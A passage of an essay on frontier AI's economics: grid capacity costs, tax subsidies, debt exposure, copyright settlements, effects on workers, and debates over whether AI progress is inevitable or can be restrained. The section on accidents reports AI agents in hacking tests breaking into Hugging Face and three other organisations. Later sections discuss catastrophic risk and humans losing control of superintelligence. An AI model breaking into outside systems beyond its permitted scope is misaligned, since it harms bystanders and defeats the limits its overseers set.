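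Direct measurement is more useful than arguing about whether a trend has changed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI assistants, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without those figures, outsiders can say only that AI now makes some AI research much cheaper, but probably not yet by enough to replace growing budgets.

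### Whether the money is buying the wrong method

Self-improvement would help less if the current approach were wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. His view is a more expert version of Fish's first premise, that existing methods can't produce machine intelligence.

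LeCun objects to training machines mainly to predict text. A child learns that unsupported objects fall long before reading about gravity, and most of what people know about the physical world never appears in writing. Predicting every detail of a video wouldn't work either, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. He wants a computer to turn what it sees into a simplified description and predict how that description will change. It could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one, which he regards as the basis of planning.

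The results of 2026 make part of this scepticism hard to defend. Systems built on language models now complete software tasks that take skilled people two working days, which requires planning in some useful sense. On CORE-Bench, where a model must rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results, success rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic. Developers made these gains by adding compute, training on problems with checkable answers and letting models use tools, without replacing the underlying neural networks.

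However, these tests cover work that a computer can set and mark, and LeCun's argument is strongest for other kinds of work. The tests provide little evidence about how a robot would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen, or about judgement that can be shown to be good only through years of experience in a job. Machine intelligence requires much of that judgement, though not the robot's physical skill. Language models may reach machine intelligence with current methods, or they may keep improving at checkable tasks while progress on other work depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

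Investors are paying for alternatives, but on a much smaller scale. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs to develop his approach. Private investors gave it about $1 billion in early 2026, an amount the four big companies spend on capital projects in half a day. If he is right, much of the big companies' investment would still be useful, because his systems are also neural networks and run on the same kinds of chips.

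A method that needed different hardware would be harder to fund. Google pays for its own chips, called TPUs, and Business Standard cites reports that they could bring in $75 billion of sales in 2027. But Google designed them for the same kind of arithmetic as Nvidia's chips. More radical designs depend more on governments. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for instance, is funding a programme that aims to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold. It has committed £42 million, about what the four companies spend in 40 minutes at their 2026 rate.

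## 2023 to 2026: costs that fall on people outside the companies

The companies' accounts leave out much of what AI development costs other people. Households near data centres may pay more for electricity, states give up tax revenue, and bystanders can lose money or data when an AI system goes wrong. If these losses are large, people who never agreed to pay for frontier AI are partly funding it.

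### Electricity customers

PJM runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in 13 American states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM buys capacity as well as electricity, meaning it pays power station owners to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak, adds a reserve and holds an auction, normally three years ahead. Roughly speaking, it accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for everyone. Utilities then pass the cost on to their customers.

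A small increase in expected demand can therefore raise the bill a lot. Suppose a grid needs 100 megawatts, and power stations offer exactly that much at $30 per megawatt per day. The next cheapest offer is $300. Without a data centre, customers pay $3,000 a day. If someone plans a data centre that needs 5 megawatts, the price rises to $300 for all 105 megawatts, and the total to $31,500. The data centre pays $1,500 of this, and the other customers pay $30,000 for the same 100 megawatts.

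PJM's real prices rose almost as steeply. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives a price of $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year from June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. The next three auctions all ended at a temporary price cap. Hammer, in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*, lists how much of each auction's cost PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centres:

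| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Cost attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $9.33 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 (cap) | $7.27 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 (cap) | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 (cap) | $6.3 billion |

The monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centres in the demand forecast, and attributes the difference to them. Across the four auctions, the difference totals $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges. Data centres pay part of this themselves, since they buy electricity. They account for very roughly a seventh of the capacity in the latest auction.

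Many of the data centres in the forecast don't exist yet. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that unbuilt ones caused about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027. If their owners cancel them, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) makes it possible to estimate the cost per household. In the first half of 2026, data centres added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour through the capacity market. A typical American home uses about 0.9 megawatt-hours a month, so

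0.9 × $11.11 ≈ $10 a month, or $120 a year

This estimate assumes utilities pass on the whole increase and spread it evenly over every unit of electricity. Many don't, because they own power stations or signed contracts at earlier prices. For that reason, PJM (2026) warns that the $16.4 billion total from its July 2026 auction isn't what customers will pay. The estimate also leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of electricity itself or on the cost of power lines. The price of electricity rose by 48 percent in that half-year, but nearly all of the increase came in January and February, which suggests winter weather was the main cause.

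Some households saw much larger increases. Hammer reports that a typical bill from PSE&G, a New Jersey utility, rose by $26.87 a month in June 2025. The state's regulator called the capacity auction "the main driver" but didn't work out how much of the increase was due to data centres.

**Whether large customers can lower bills.** *Pennsylvania Activists Urge Lawmakers to Help Curb Soaring Electric Bills* (Hurdle, 2026) reports that the data-centre industry denies being the cause of rising bills. The industry's best argument is that much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and sells a million megawatt-hours, so it has to charge $100 for each one to cover that cost. If a data centre buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours, the charge falls to $80. But if the utility also has to spend an extra $30 million a year on new lines for the data centre,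 the charge rises to $104. So a large customer lowers other people's bills only while the grid has spare capacity or can add it cheaply.

For a long time, many American grids did have spare capacity. *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), a paper from the utility-funded research institute EPRI, estimates that doubling data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 4 percent between 2015 and 2024. It tries to correct for companies choosing to build where electricity is already cheap. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, also finds that growing demand has historically coincided with lower prices, but cautions that recent trends in PJM may differ. The EPRI estimate ends in 2024, before the first of PJM's very expensive auctions began to affect bills in June 2025.

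Outside PJM, the effects look smaller. Shipley Energy's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US* cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that data centres have raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide. Wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price, so this would add 1 to 3 percent to bills. In the Midwestern grid next to PJM, capacity prices fell by more than 40 percent in the latest auction as companies offered more supply, much of it solar. PJM therefore shows how bad the problem can get, and multiplying its $120 by the number of American households would overstate the national cost.

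PJM's own decisions may also have raised its prices. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, estimate that errors in its planning model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry. Their explanation is compatible with the monitor's, because a planning error costs residents more when supplies are already short. For the same reason, one can't simply add the $12 billion to the $29.4 billion.

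In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a voluntary pledge at the White House. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they guaranteed that their data centres would not raise household electricity costs. They promised to build, bring or buy the power they need, along with any new power lines, and to pay for both whether or not they use the electricity.

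Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction at the same price. A company that pays its whole bill still raises the price for its neighbours, as in the invented example. Bowring wants data centres to sign contracts for their own power stations or buy capacity in a separate auction.

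PJM has moved some way towards this. In August 2026 it asked federal regulators to approve a plan to reduce power in emergencies, from June 2027, to new customers of 50 megawatts or more that had not arranged their own capacity. Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, explains that PJM would then stop buying capacity for these customers in the main auction. But it might pay them for the interruptions, and the states would have to decide which customers bear that cost.

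In November consumer advocates from five states asked regulators to postpone PJM's next auction, scheduled for 9 to 15 December, until PJM removed data centres from the forecast. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that the monitor expected data centres to add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board agreed that data centres were a root cause of the shortage but refused to wait. It pointed out that the previous two auctions had bought too little capacity for a reliable supply, and that the cap would keep prices from rising further.

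State rules could turn the pledge into an obligation. In October Pennsylvania's consumer advocate filed a complaint against the utility PPL, arguing that its binding rules don't fully reflect its public promises. PPL says it is committed to making large customers pay the costs of their projects. The state's regulator won't decide until July 2027, according to the Times Leader's *Pa. consumer advocate files complaint*.

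### Taxpayers

More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. Where the tax is 6 percent, the exemption saves a company $600 million on $10 billion of chips. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission.

The companies reply that they bring construction work and local tax revenue. The commission's 2024 study partly supports this. The commission credited the industry with 74,000 jobs in Virginia, most of them in construction, and found that data centres provided almost a third of one county's revenue. In 2019 the commission had estimated that most of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. But if Virginia gains a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, the country gains nothing in return for the lost tax. Each state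 has a reason to offer the exemption, though all might be better off if none did.

The federal government also helps by letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits at once. A 2025 law made this permanent. Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of chips. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the deduction cuts its tax by $2.1 billion in the first year, compared with $420 million a year if it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years. The total is the same, so the government is in effect lending the company $1.68 billion and collecting it over the next four years. At 5 percent interest, borrowing that money would cost the company about $210 million, or 2 percent of the price of the chips. A company with no taxable profit gets no immediate benefit.

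A government guarantee for AI debt would expose taxpayers to far larger losses. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, meaning it would repay lenders if the borrower couldn't. She soon withdrew the suggestion. Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. A week earlier, though, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

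A guarantee looks free until someone defaults. If the government guaranteed $100 billion of loans with a 10 percent chance of default, and lenders could recover 40 percent of their money from the borrower's assets, the expected cost would be

$100 billion × 0.10 × 0.60 = $6 billion

Lenders would also charge less interest, so the borrower could afford projects that investors would otherwise reject. Even without a formal promise, lenders may expect a rescue if they think the failure of a large AI company would damage the whole economy. Altman's statement can't remove that expectation, because a future government would decide whether to step in.

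### Savers and lenders

If a data centre earns less than its owners hoped, they lose money before its lenders do. Suppose it costs $10 billion, of which the owners provide $2 billion and lenders $8 billion. If it is then worth only $5 billion, the owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion.

Recent deals make it harder to see which people outside the companies bear the costs. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a company to build a data centre in Louisiana. The Blue Owl funds own 80 percent of the company, which borrowed about $27 billion, most of it from bond funds managed by Pimco. Meta rents the data centre and can leave after a few years, but it promised to cover part of any fall in the building's value if it leaves. Meta, Blue Owl's investors and people who save through bond funds would therefore share a loss, and few of those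 savers could work out how much of it would be theirs.

Investors who knowingly take a risk for profit don't bear an external cost. A fund manager who buys an AI company's bonds, for example, chooses the risk and collects interest in return. It's less clear that people whose pensions are in index funds chose this risk, because those funds automatically buy shares in every large company. The seven largest American technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 share index at the end of 2025. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracked the index had about $33,000 in those companies' shares, and would lose about $16,500 if the shares fell by half.

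In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a stock market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. Most of that would be recent gains. But people who feel poorer spend less, so workers at companies that never invested in AI, who had no part in the decision to fund it, could also lose their jobs.

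The companies' main defence, that they paid for data centres out of their own earnings, became weaker as they borrowed more in 2026.

### Buyers of memory chips

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. It takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If a factory switches 30 percent of its capacity from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, buyers of ordinary memory lose 30 percent of the factory's supply, and AI companies gain only about a third as many gigabytes as those buyers lose.

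Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's main type of computer memory. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 silicon wafers a month, which press reports put at about 40 percent of world output. Reuters reported that Samsung raised the price of a 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September to $239 in November. In December Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. Early in 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to almost double in one quarter.

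A buyer who needed one such module therefore paid $90 more, before any later increases. Phone and computer makers had to raise prices or sell machines with less memory. This matters most to people who buy the cheapest machines.

Higher prices transfer wealth from buyers to sellers rather than destroying it, as an accident would. The $90 goes to the manufacturer and helps pay for new factories that may eventually lower prices. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and usually treat it as a normal part of a market. Much of PJM's $29.4 billion likewise goes to the owners of power stations. However, high prices eventually help buyers only if they lead to more supply, and PJM's July auction attracted 525 megawatts of new or expanded generation, against a shortfall of 6,831 megawatts.

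### Authors

Developers trained language models on millions of books without asking the authors. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, so it comes to

$1.5 billion ÷ 482,000 ≈ $3,100 per work

before lawyers' fees, and authors usually share the rest with their publishers. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files. Many were duplicates, and many other books didn't qualify because nobody had registered their copyright in the United States in time.

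The payment was for piracy rather than training. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was "fair use", an exception to American copyright law. The companies rely on this exception, comparing a model to a person who reads books and then writes something different. In the same week another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors with better evidence might win. He worried that models could flood the market with competing books, which no human reader could do.

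A voluntary deal that HarperCollins offered authors in 2024 gives some idea of what permission to train AI on a book is worth. The publisher proposed a three-year licence for $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. Anthropic paid less than $5,000 per work, and only after authors sued. The whole settlement equalled about eight days of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

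### Workers

AI may hurt young workers more than anyone else, because employers can give it the routine tasks they used to give beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have used payroll records to study this since 2025 in their "Canaries in the Coal Mine" project. Their August 2026 update finds that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. The gap was 13 percent in the first version a year earlier. The update also finds no widespread displacement of workers.

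A gap of 19 percent doesn't mean that 19 percent of these people lost their jobs. If employment falls from 100 to 85 in exposed jobs and rises from 100 to 105 in the comparison group, the gap is 19 percent. Employers can also create it just by hiring fewer beginners.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, can be done from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work at home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. If this is the main cause, young workers should also be doing badly in remote jobs that AI can't do well, and the problem should have started with the pandemic in 2020 rather than after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Both causes could contribute, since computers can often do the tasks that people can do from home.

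Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, which is another reason for caution. This doesn't rule out the Stanford result, because graduates who can't get an exposed job may take a worse one or go back to university, and neither group counts as unemployed. But it makes it unlikely that there has been a general collapse in graduate employment.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. His forecast goes far beyond the evidence, but if he believes it, he expects his company to impose very large losses on workers it has no obligation to compensate.

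### Strangers harmed by accidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, published their findings and paused some of their work. The affected organisations still had to find out what the agents had done and secure their systems.

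Victims can sue under American law in several ways, but none fits well. The federal law against computer hacking lets them claim damages, but it applies to people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and the developers hadn't meant their agents to attack anyone. An employer is usually liable for what its staff do at work, but the law doesn't treat a program as an employee. That leaves negligence, which requires a victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and most losses from an intrusion are of that kind.

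In January 2026, California barred people who developed or used an AI system from using the defence that it acted autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care. In the European Union, new product liability rules apply to software sold from December 2026 and don't require proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim under them, so they wouldn't help a company whose systems an AI agent had damaged.

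Victims may also be unable to collect from anyone's insurance. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, because they couldn't tell how large the losses might be.

### Catastrophic risk as an external cost

A company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Suppose an AI project has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the company behind it is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $1 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying $1 trillion. Society would gain from a $5 billion precaution that removed the risk, but the company would lose money by paying for it. If the accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit would have no effect.

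In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been much worse, courts should make the developer pay for the risk as well as the damage. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage, and the same carelessness had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster was $100 million, so the developer would pay $110 million. This would make companies care about disasters before one happens. But juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual damage, as they would be in this example.

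Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer has a reason to inspect the developer and to charge careless ones more. Nuclear power has worked this way in the United States since 1957. Each operator has to buy insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The insurance and the fund together cover about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at over 20 trillion yen, well above $100 billion. A similar scheme for AI would compensate people for moderate accidents but leave them to bear most of the cost of a disaster.

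It's hard to say how much this risk should count in the total. If we value each of eight billion lives at just $1 million, human extinction would be an $8,000 trillion loss, and a one in 100,000 chance of it would cost $80 billion. That is more than ten times what the monitor attributes to data centres in PJM's latest auction. But anyone can get a much larger or smaller answer by choosing a different probability, and there is no accident record to check that choice against. I. J. Good's estimate of a machine's benefits had the same defect. Still, the calculation shows that a developer who puts the chance at one in 1,000 or higher can't consistently call the external cost small.

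### Benefits that also reach outsiders

Innovations often benefit people who did not fund or develop them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their inventions over the previous half-century. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI turns out to be similar, the companies' profits will be small compared with what everyone else gains.

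Some of those gains already exist. In 2022 DeepMind released free predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, which researchers use to study diseases and design drugs. Brynjolfsson and the economist Avinash Collis asked people how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that in 2024 it was worth $97 billion more to American users than they had paid for it. That is several times the yearly cost of the data centres to PJM's customers, although the estimate relies on survey answers.

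However, the people who bear the costs don't always share in the gains. A retired couple in New Jersey who don't use AI still pay for the extra capacity, and a medical discovery in 2035 won't compensate a graduate who couldn't find a first job in 2026. A net benefit means that the winners could compensate the losers, but they will do so only if someone makes them.

The companies could easily afford to cover the losses that have a clear price. The monitor's figure for PJM averages $7.35 billion a year. Adding Virginia's lost tax and all of Anthropic's settlement brings the total to just under $10 billion, or about 1.3 percent of what the four largest companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. Even if the true national figure were five times as high, charging them for all of it would add less than 7 percent to that spending. So the project doesn't depend on hidden subsidies of this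 kind, and making the companies pay would compensate a lot of people without slowing the project much.

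## 2025 to 2026: claims of inevitability and attempts to slow down

Making AI companies pay for the losses they cause would hardly slow them down, so people who want slower progress need another method. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think nothing will work for long. They argue that independent inventors keep reaching the same results, that machines able to replace workers would be too valuable to give up, and that any country that refused them would soon fall far behind. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work, which was a small test of these claims.

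### Inventors with the same idea

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any particular inventor. They also thought that nobody could know inventions in advance, which makes it harder to use their list to support a forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton later found 261 cases, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

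A list of coincidences can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5 percent of projects would be beaten to their result by the time they ended. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly all their protein models in one database, 2.9 percent of proteins had independent discoverers. The rate for American patents was far lower. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, or about 0.02 percent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from a similar period.

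Clancy then asks what happens to an idea if the person working on it gives up. Suppose there is a 2.5 percent chance each year that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody does so for 20 years is

0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the idea would probably stay unknown for two decades. Research by isolated groups also suggests that rediscovery can be slow. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides lost most of their access to each other's journals, and their choice of topics drifted apart year by year. After the Cold War, a Harvard mathematician found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a type of problem that had defeated him for 20 years.

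These cases count against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that isolated societies converge on the same technologies, such as the wheel. But Drago points out in *Technocalvinism*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to Mechanize, that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and didn't use them for transport.

However, the average idea is a poor guide to machine intelligence, because so many people are already trying to develop it. Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton similarly called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are focused on the problem. If this attention from investigators raised the yearly chance of success from 2.5 percent to a hypothetical 30 percent, the chance of nobody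 succeeding in 20 years would fall from 60 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

But that attention costs money, hundreds of billions of dollars a year for frontier AI. The history of independent invention is good evidence that no single researcher or company is indispensable, but not that the work would continue if the funding stopped.

### Value and rivalry

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI could raise productivity in almost every industry, because a machine can in principle do any task. In their example, a person has to push a vacuum cleaner, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms without human help. They expect companies that replace workers to outcompete those that give workers better tools.

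In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that staff at AI companies make a similar argument, that AGI is too useful not to build and that somebody less responsible will build it if they don't. He answers that technology results from deliberate human choices, which people have influenced before. This is true, but it doesn't answer the argument from rivalry, that competition pushes people to the same choice even though they choose freely.

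Fernando Borretti gives a better answer in *On Inevitability*. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. If they did, its builders wouldn't collect the economic benefits, and China would have as much reason as the United States not to build it.

Whether this removes the incentive to race depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose the first country to succeed gains 10 and its rival loses 10, but if anyone builds the machine there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each country 100 instead. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first. The expected results for one country are:

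| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 0 | −19 |
| Country builds | −1 | −10 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival builds or refrains. Each will therefore do what it expects the other to do, and an agreement that both can verify might be enough to stop the race.

If the chance of disaster is only 5 percent, building alone is worth 4.5, so each country builds regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. With these invented payoffs, each country's incentives change when the chance of disaster reaches about 9 percent. Borretti's argument therefore works only if governments believe the danger is high. It is also weaker for machine intelligence that people can control than for the superintelligence he has in mind.

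His other objection is that only two companies, both in the same city, can push the frontier forward, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to do it. He asks how something so centralised can be inevitable. His count leaves out some close followers. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's new model, which anyone can download, scores about 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58. But even ten such companies would be few enough for governments to find and regulate.

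### If five builders each toss a coin

Suppose five companies are able to build machine intelligence, and each has a 50 percent chance of stopping. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stop is

0.5⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3 percent

If one shared cause decides for all five, it is 50 percent. The individual companies are equally willing to stop in both cases.

Most real situations fall somewhere in between. Let s be the probability that a shared cause decides for everyone, p the probability that any one company stops, and n the number of companies. Then

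P(all stop) = s × p + (1 − s) × pⁿ

With five companies and p at 0.5, raising s from 0 to 0.5 increases the chance that all stop from 3 percent to about 27 percent. The number of companies matters much less when s is 0.5. With 20 companies, the chance would still be about 25 percent.

The same arithmetic explains why a company might see little point in stopping alone. When all five companies decide independently, the chance that at least one continues is about 97 percent. If one company stops for certain and the other four still decide independently, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, so the company would give up its business to reduce the chance by about three percentage points.

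A shared cause doesn't make stopping alone more effective. If a law will halt all five companies, a company that stops a week earlier achieves almost nothing. A company that wants the whole field to stop would do better to campaign for the law. It could also try to set an example. If each of the other four independently had an 80 percent chance of copying it, the chance that all four would stop is 41 percent.

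The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest details. A war over Taiwan or a joint export ban could cut off new chips to most AI developers at once. Progress would slow but not stop, because developers would keep their existing chips and could continue to improve their methods. China is also developing its own chip supply.

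Several AI companies depend on the same investors, so a loss of confidence like the one in October 2026 could affect them all at once. A company with large earnings from other products could keep going longer than one that relies on new investment.

Borretti observes that the researchers who can advance the frontier keep moving between the same few companies. Drago makes a similar point and reports that Meta had to raise a billion-dollar offer by half to persuade one researcher to join. If enough of these researchers refused to work on machine intelligence, every company building it would struggle to replace them. But they would have to agree to refuse, and each would give up a great deal of money.

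Governments have the most direct means of stopping all AI developers, through laws and treaties. The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes global limits that would keep AI's general capability at roughly a human level. It argues that companies could still run a very large industry within those limits, which would make the limits easier for governments to accept. But a limit at the human level would still permit machine intelligence and rule out only systems more capable than that.

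A halt also has to last. If it has a 90 percent chance of holding each year, it has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of holding for ten years and a 12 percent chance of holding for 20. Barnett and colleagues therefore have a stronger case over several decades than over the next five years.

### Technologies that people restrained

Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail when a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because people could burn coal and gas instead, and that human cloning might take decades or even centuries to give anyone much of an advantage. In contrast, smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the nineteenth century despite an export ban. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread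 over the internet.

Drago calls this reasoning unfalsifiable. If people successfully give up a technology, a determinist can say afterwards that its advantages can't have been decisive. A fair test of the rule requires a technology whose advantages were obvious before anyone knew whether restraint would work. Nuclear weapons are probably the best example, and Barnett and colleagues use them as evidence for their side.

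The evidence from nuclear weapons is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine do. Sweden and Switzerland abandoned their programmes, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Many countries that refrained could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but their restraint still mattered. But limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is different from preventing the first one, and machine intelligence exists as soon as one builder succeeds. The United States built the first bomb in secret during a world war, with no treaty or inspectors to stop it, so the case doesn't show what a serious attempt at prevention would have achieved.

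Restraint also depends on whether others can detect a violation. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes a large plant and specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. Biological weapons are easier to hide. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme, partly in laboratories that also did civilian work. A small team can hide medical research too. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and most of his colleagues learned of it only after the twins were born.

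A frontier data centre is as easy to spot as an enrichment plant, because it needs an enormous building and as much electricity as a city. It is harder to see what the chips inside are doing, since the same chips can train a banned model or run office software. Inspectors would need access to the chips or reliable records of their use. A trained model is a file that others can copy, much like encryption software, so a ban would be easiest to enforce before training.

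A ban would also become harder to enforce as training methods improved. Suppose a training run takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After five years it would take about 400 chips, which would fit in a small server room. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a ban, but many researchers would lose their funding and most of their computing power. How much they could still achieve is uncertain, for the same reason that nobody knows how far progress would slow if spending stopped growing.

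Unlike cloning, AI also has millions of paying customers who would object to losing it. Drago therefore prefers redirecting the technology to stopping it. He points out that governments subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and suggests similar support for AI that helps workers rather than replacing them. His example shows that deliberate spending can change which technology succeeds. But electricity from wind does the same job as electricity from coal, whereas an employer who wants to save on wages may not accept a better tool in place of a machine that needs no worker.

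### Rival views of history

Fisher and Severini think better technical knowledge won't settle the dispute. They say people disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress tends to accelerate, continue steadily or slow down. Whether someone expects an explosion depends on whether they think innovations make further innovation easier or each advance creates new bottlenecks.

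The long argument between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis is a good example. Modis supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, but he thinks Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for exponential growth. An S-curve starts out almost exponentially and then levels off. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts almost identically but can't exceed 1,000. After five years they have reached 32 and 31, so an observer with slightly inaccurate data couldn't yet tell them apart. After ten years they have reached 1,024 and 506.

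Fisher and Severini don't trust S-curves either. In 2005 Modis used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but it has since reached about 92 percent in the United States. They conclude that historians and philosophers should have a larger part in the debate. Their conclusion is persuasive for forecasts that cover a century, where the choice of curve largely determines the answer. A theory of history is little help in forecasting the next five years, which depend more on how many chips the factories can make and how long investors will keep paying.

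The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that these companies benefit from the belief that AGI is close. It said the belief keeps investors paying for computing and gives governments an excuse to put off dealing with existing AI. The institute also blames people who warn of extinction for making the technology look more powerful than it is. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence about present methods. The institute's argument about motives is stronger, but companies could benefit from the belief even if it is true.

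Drago makes a similar argument about Mechanize, which ended its essay by advertising for engineers. If automation were inevitable, he says, the company wouldn't need to persuade anyone to help. But Barnett and colleagues say they want to make automation happen sooner, so they can recruit people without contradicting themselves. The advertisement does more to undermine any suggestion that the date of automation is fixed.

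### Attempts to prove that it is impossible

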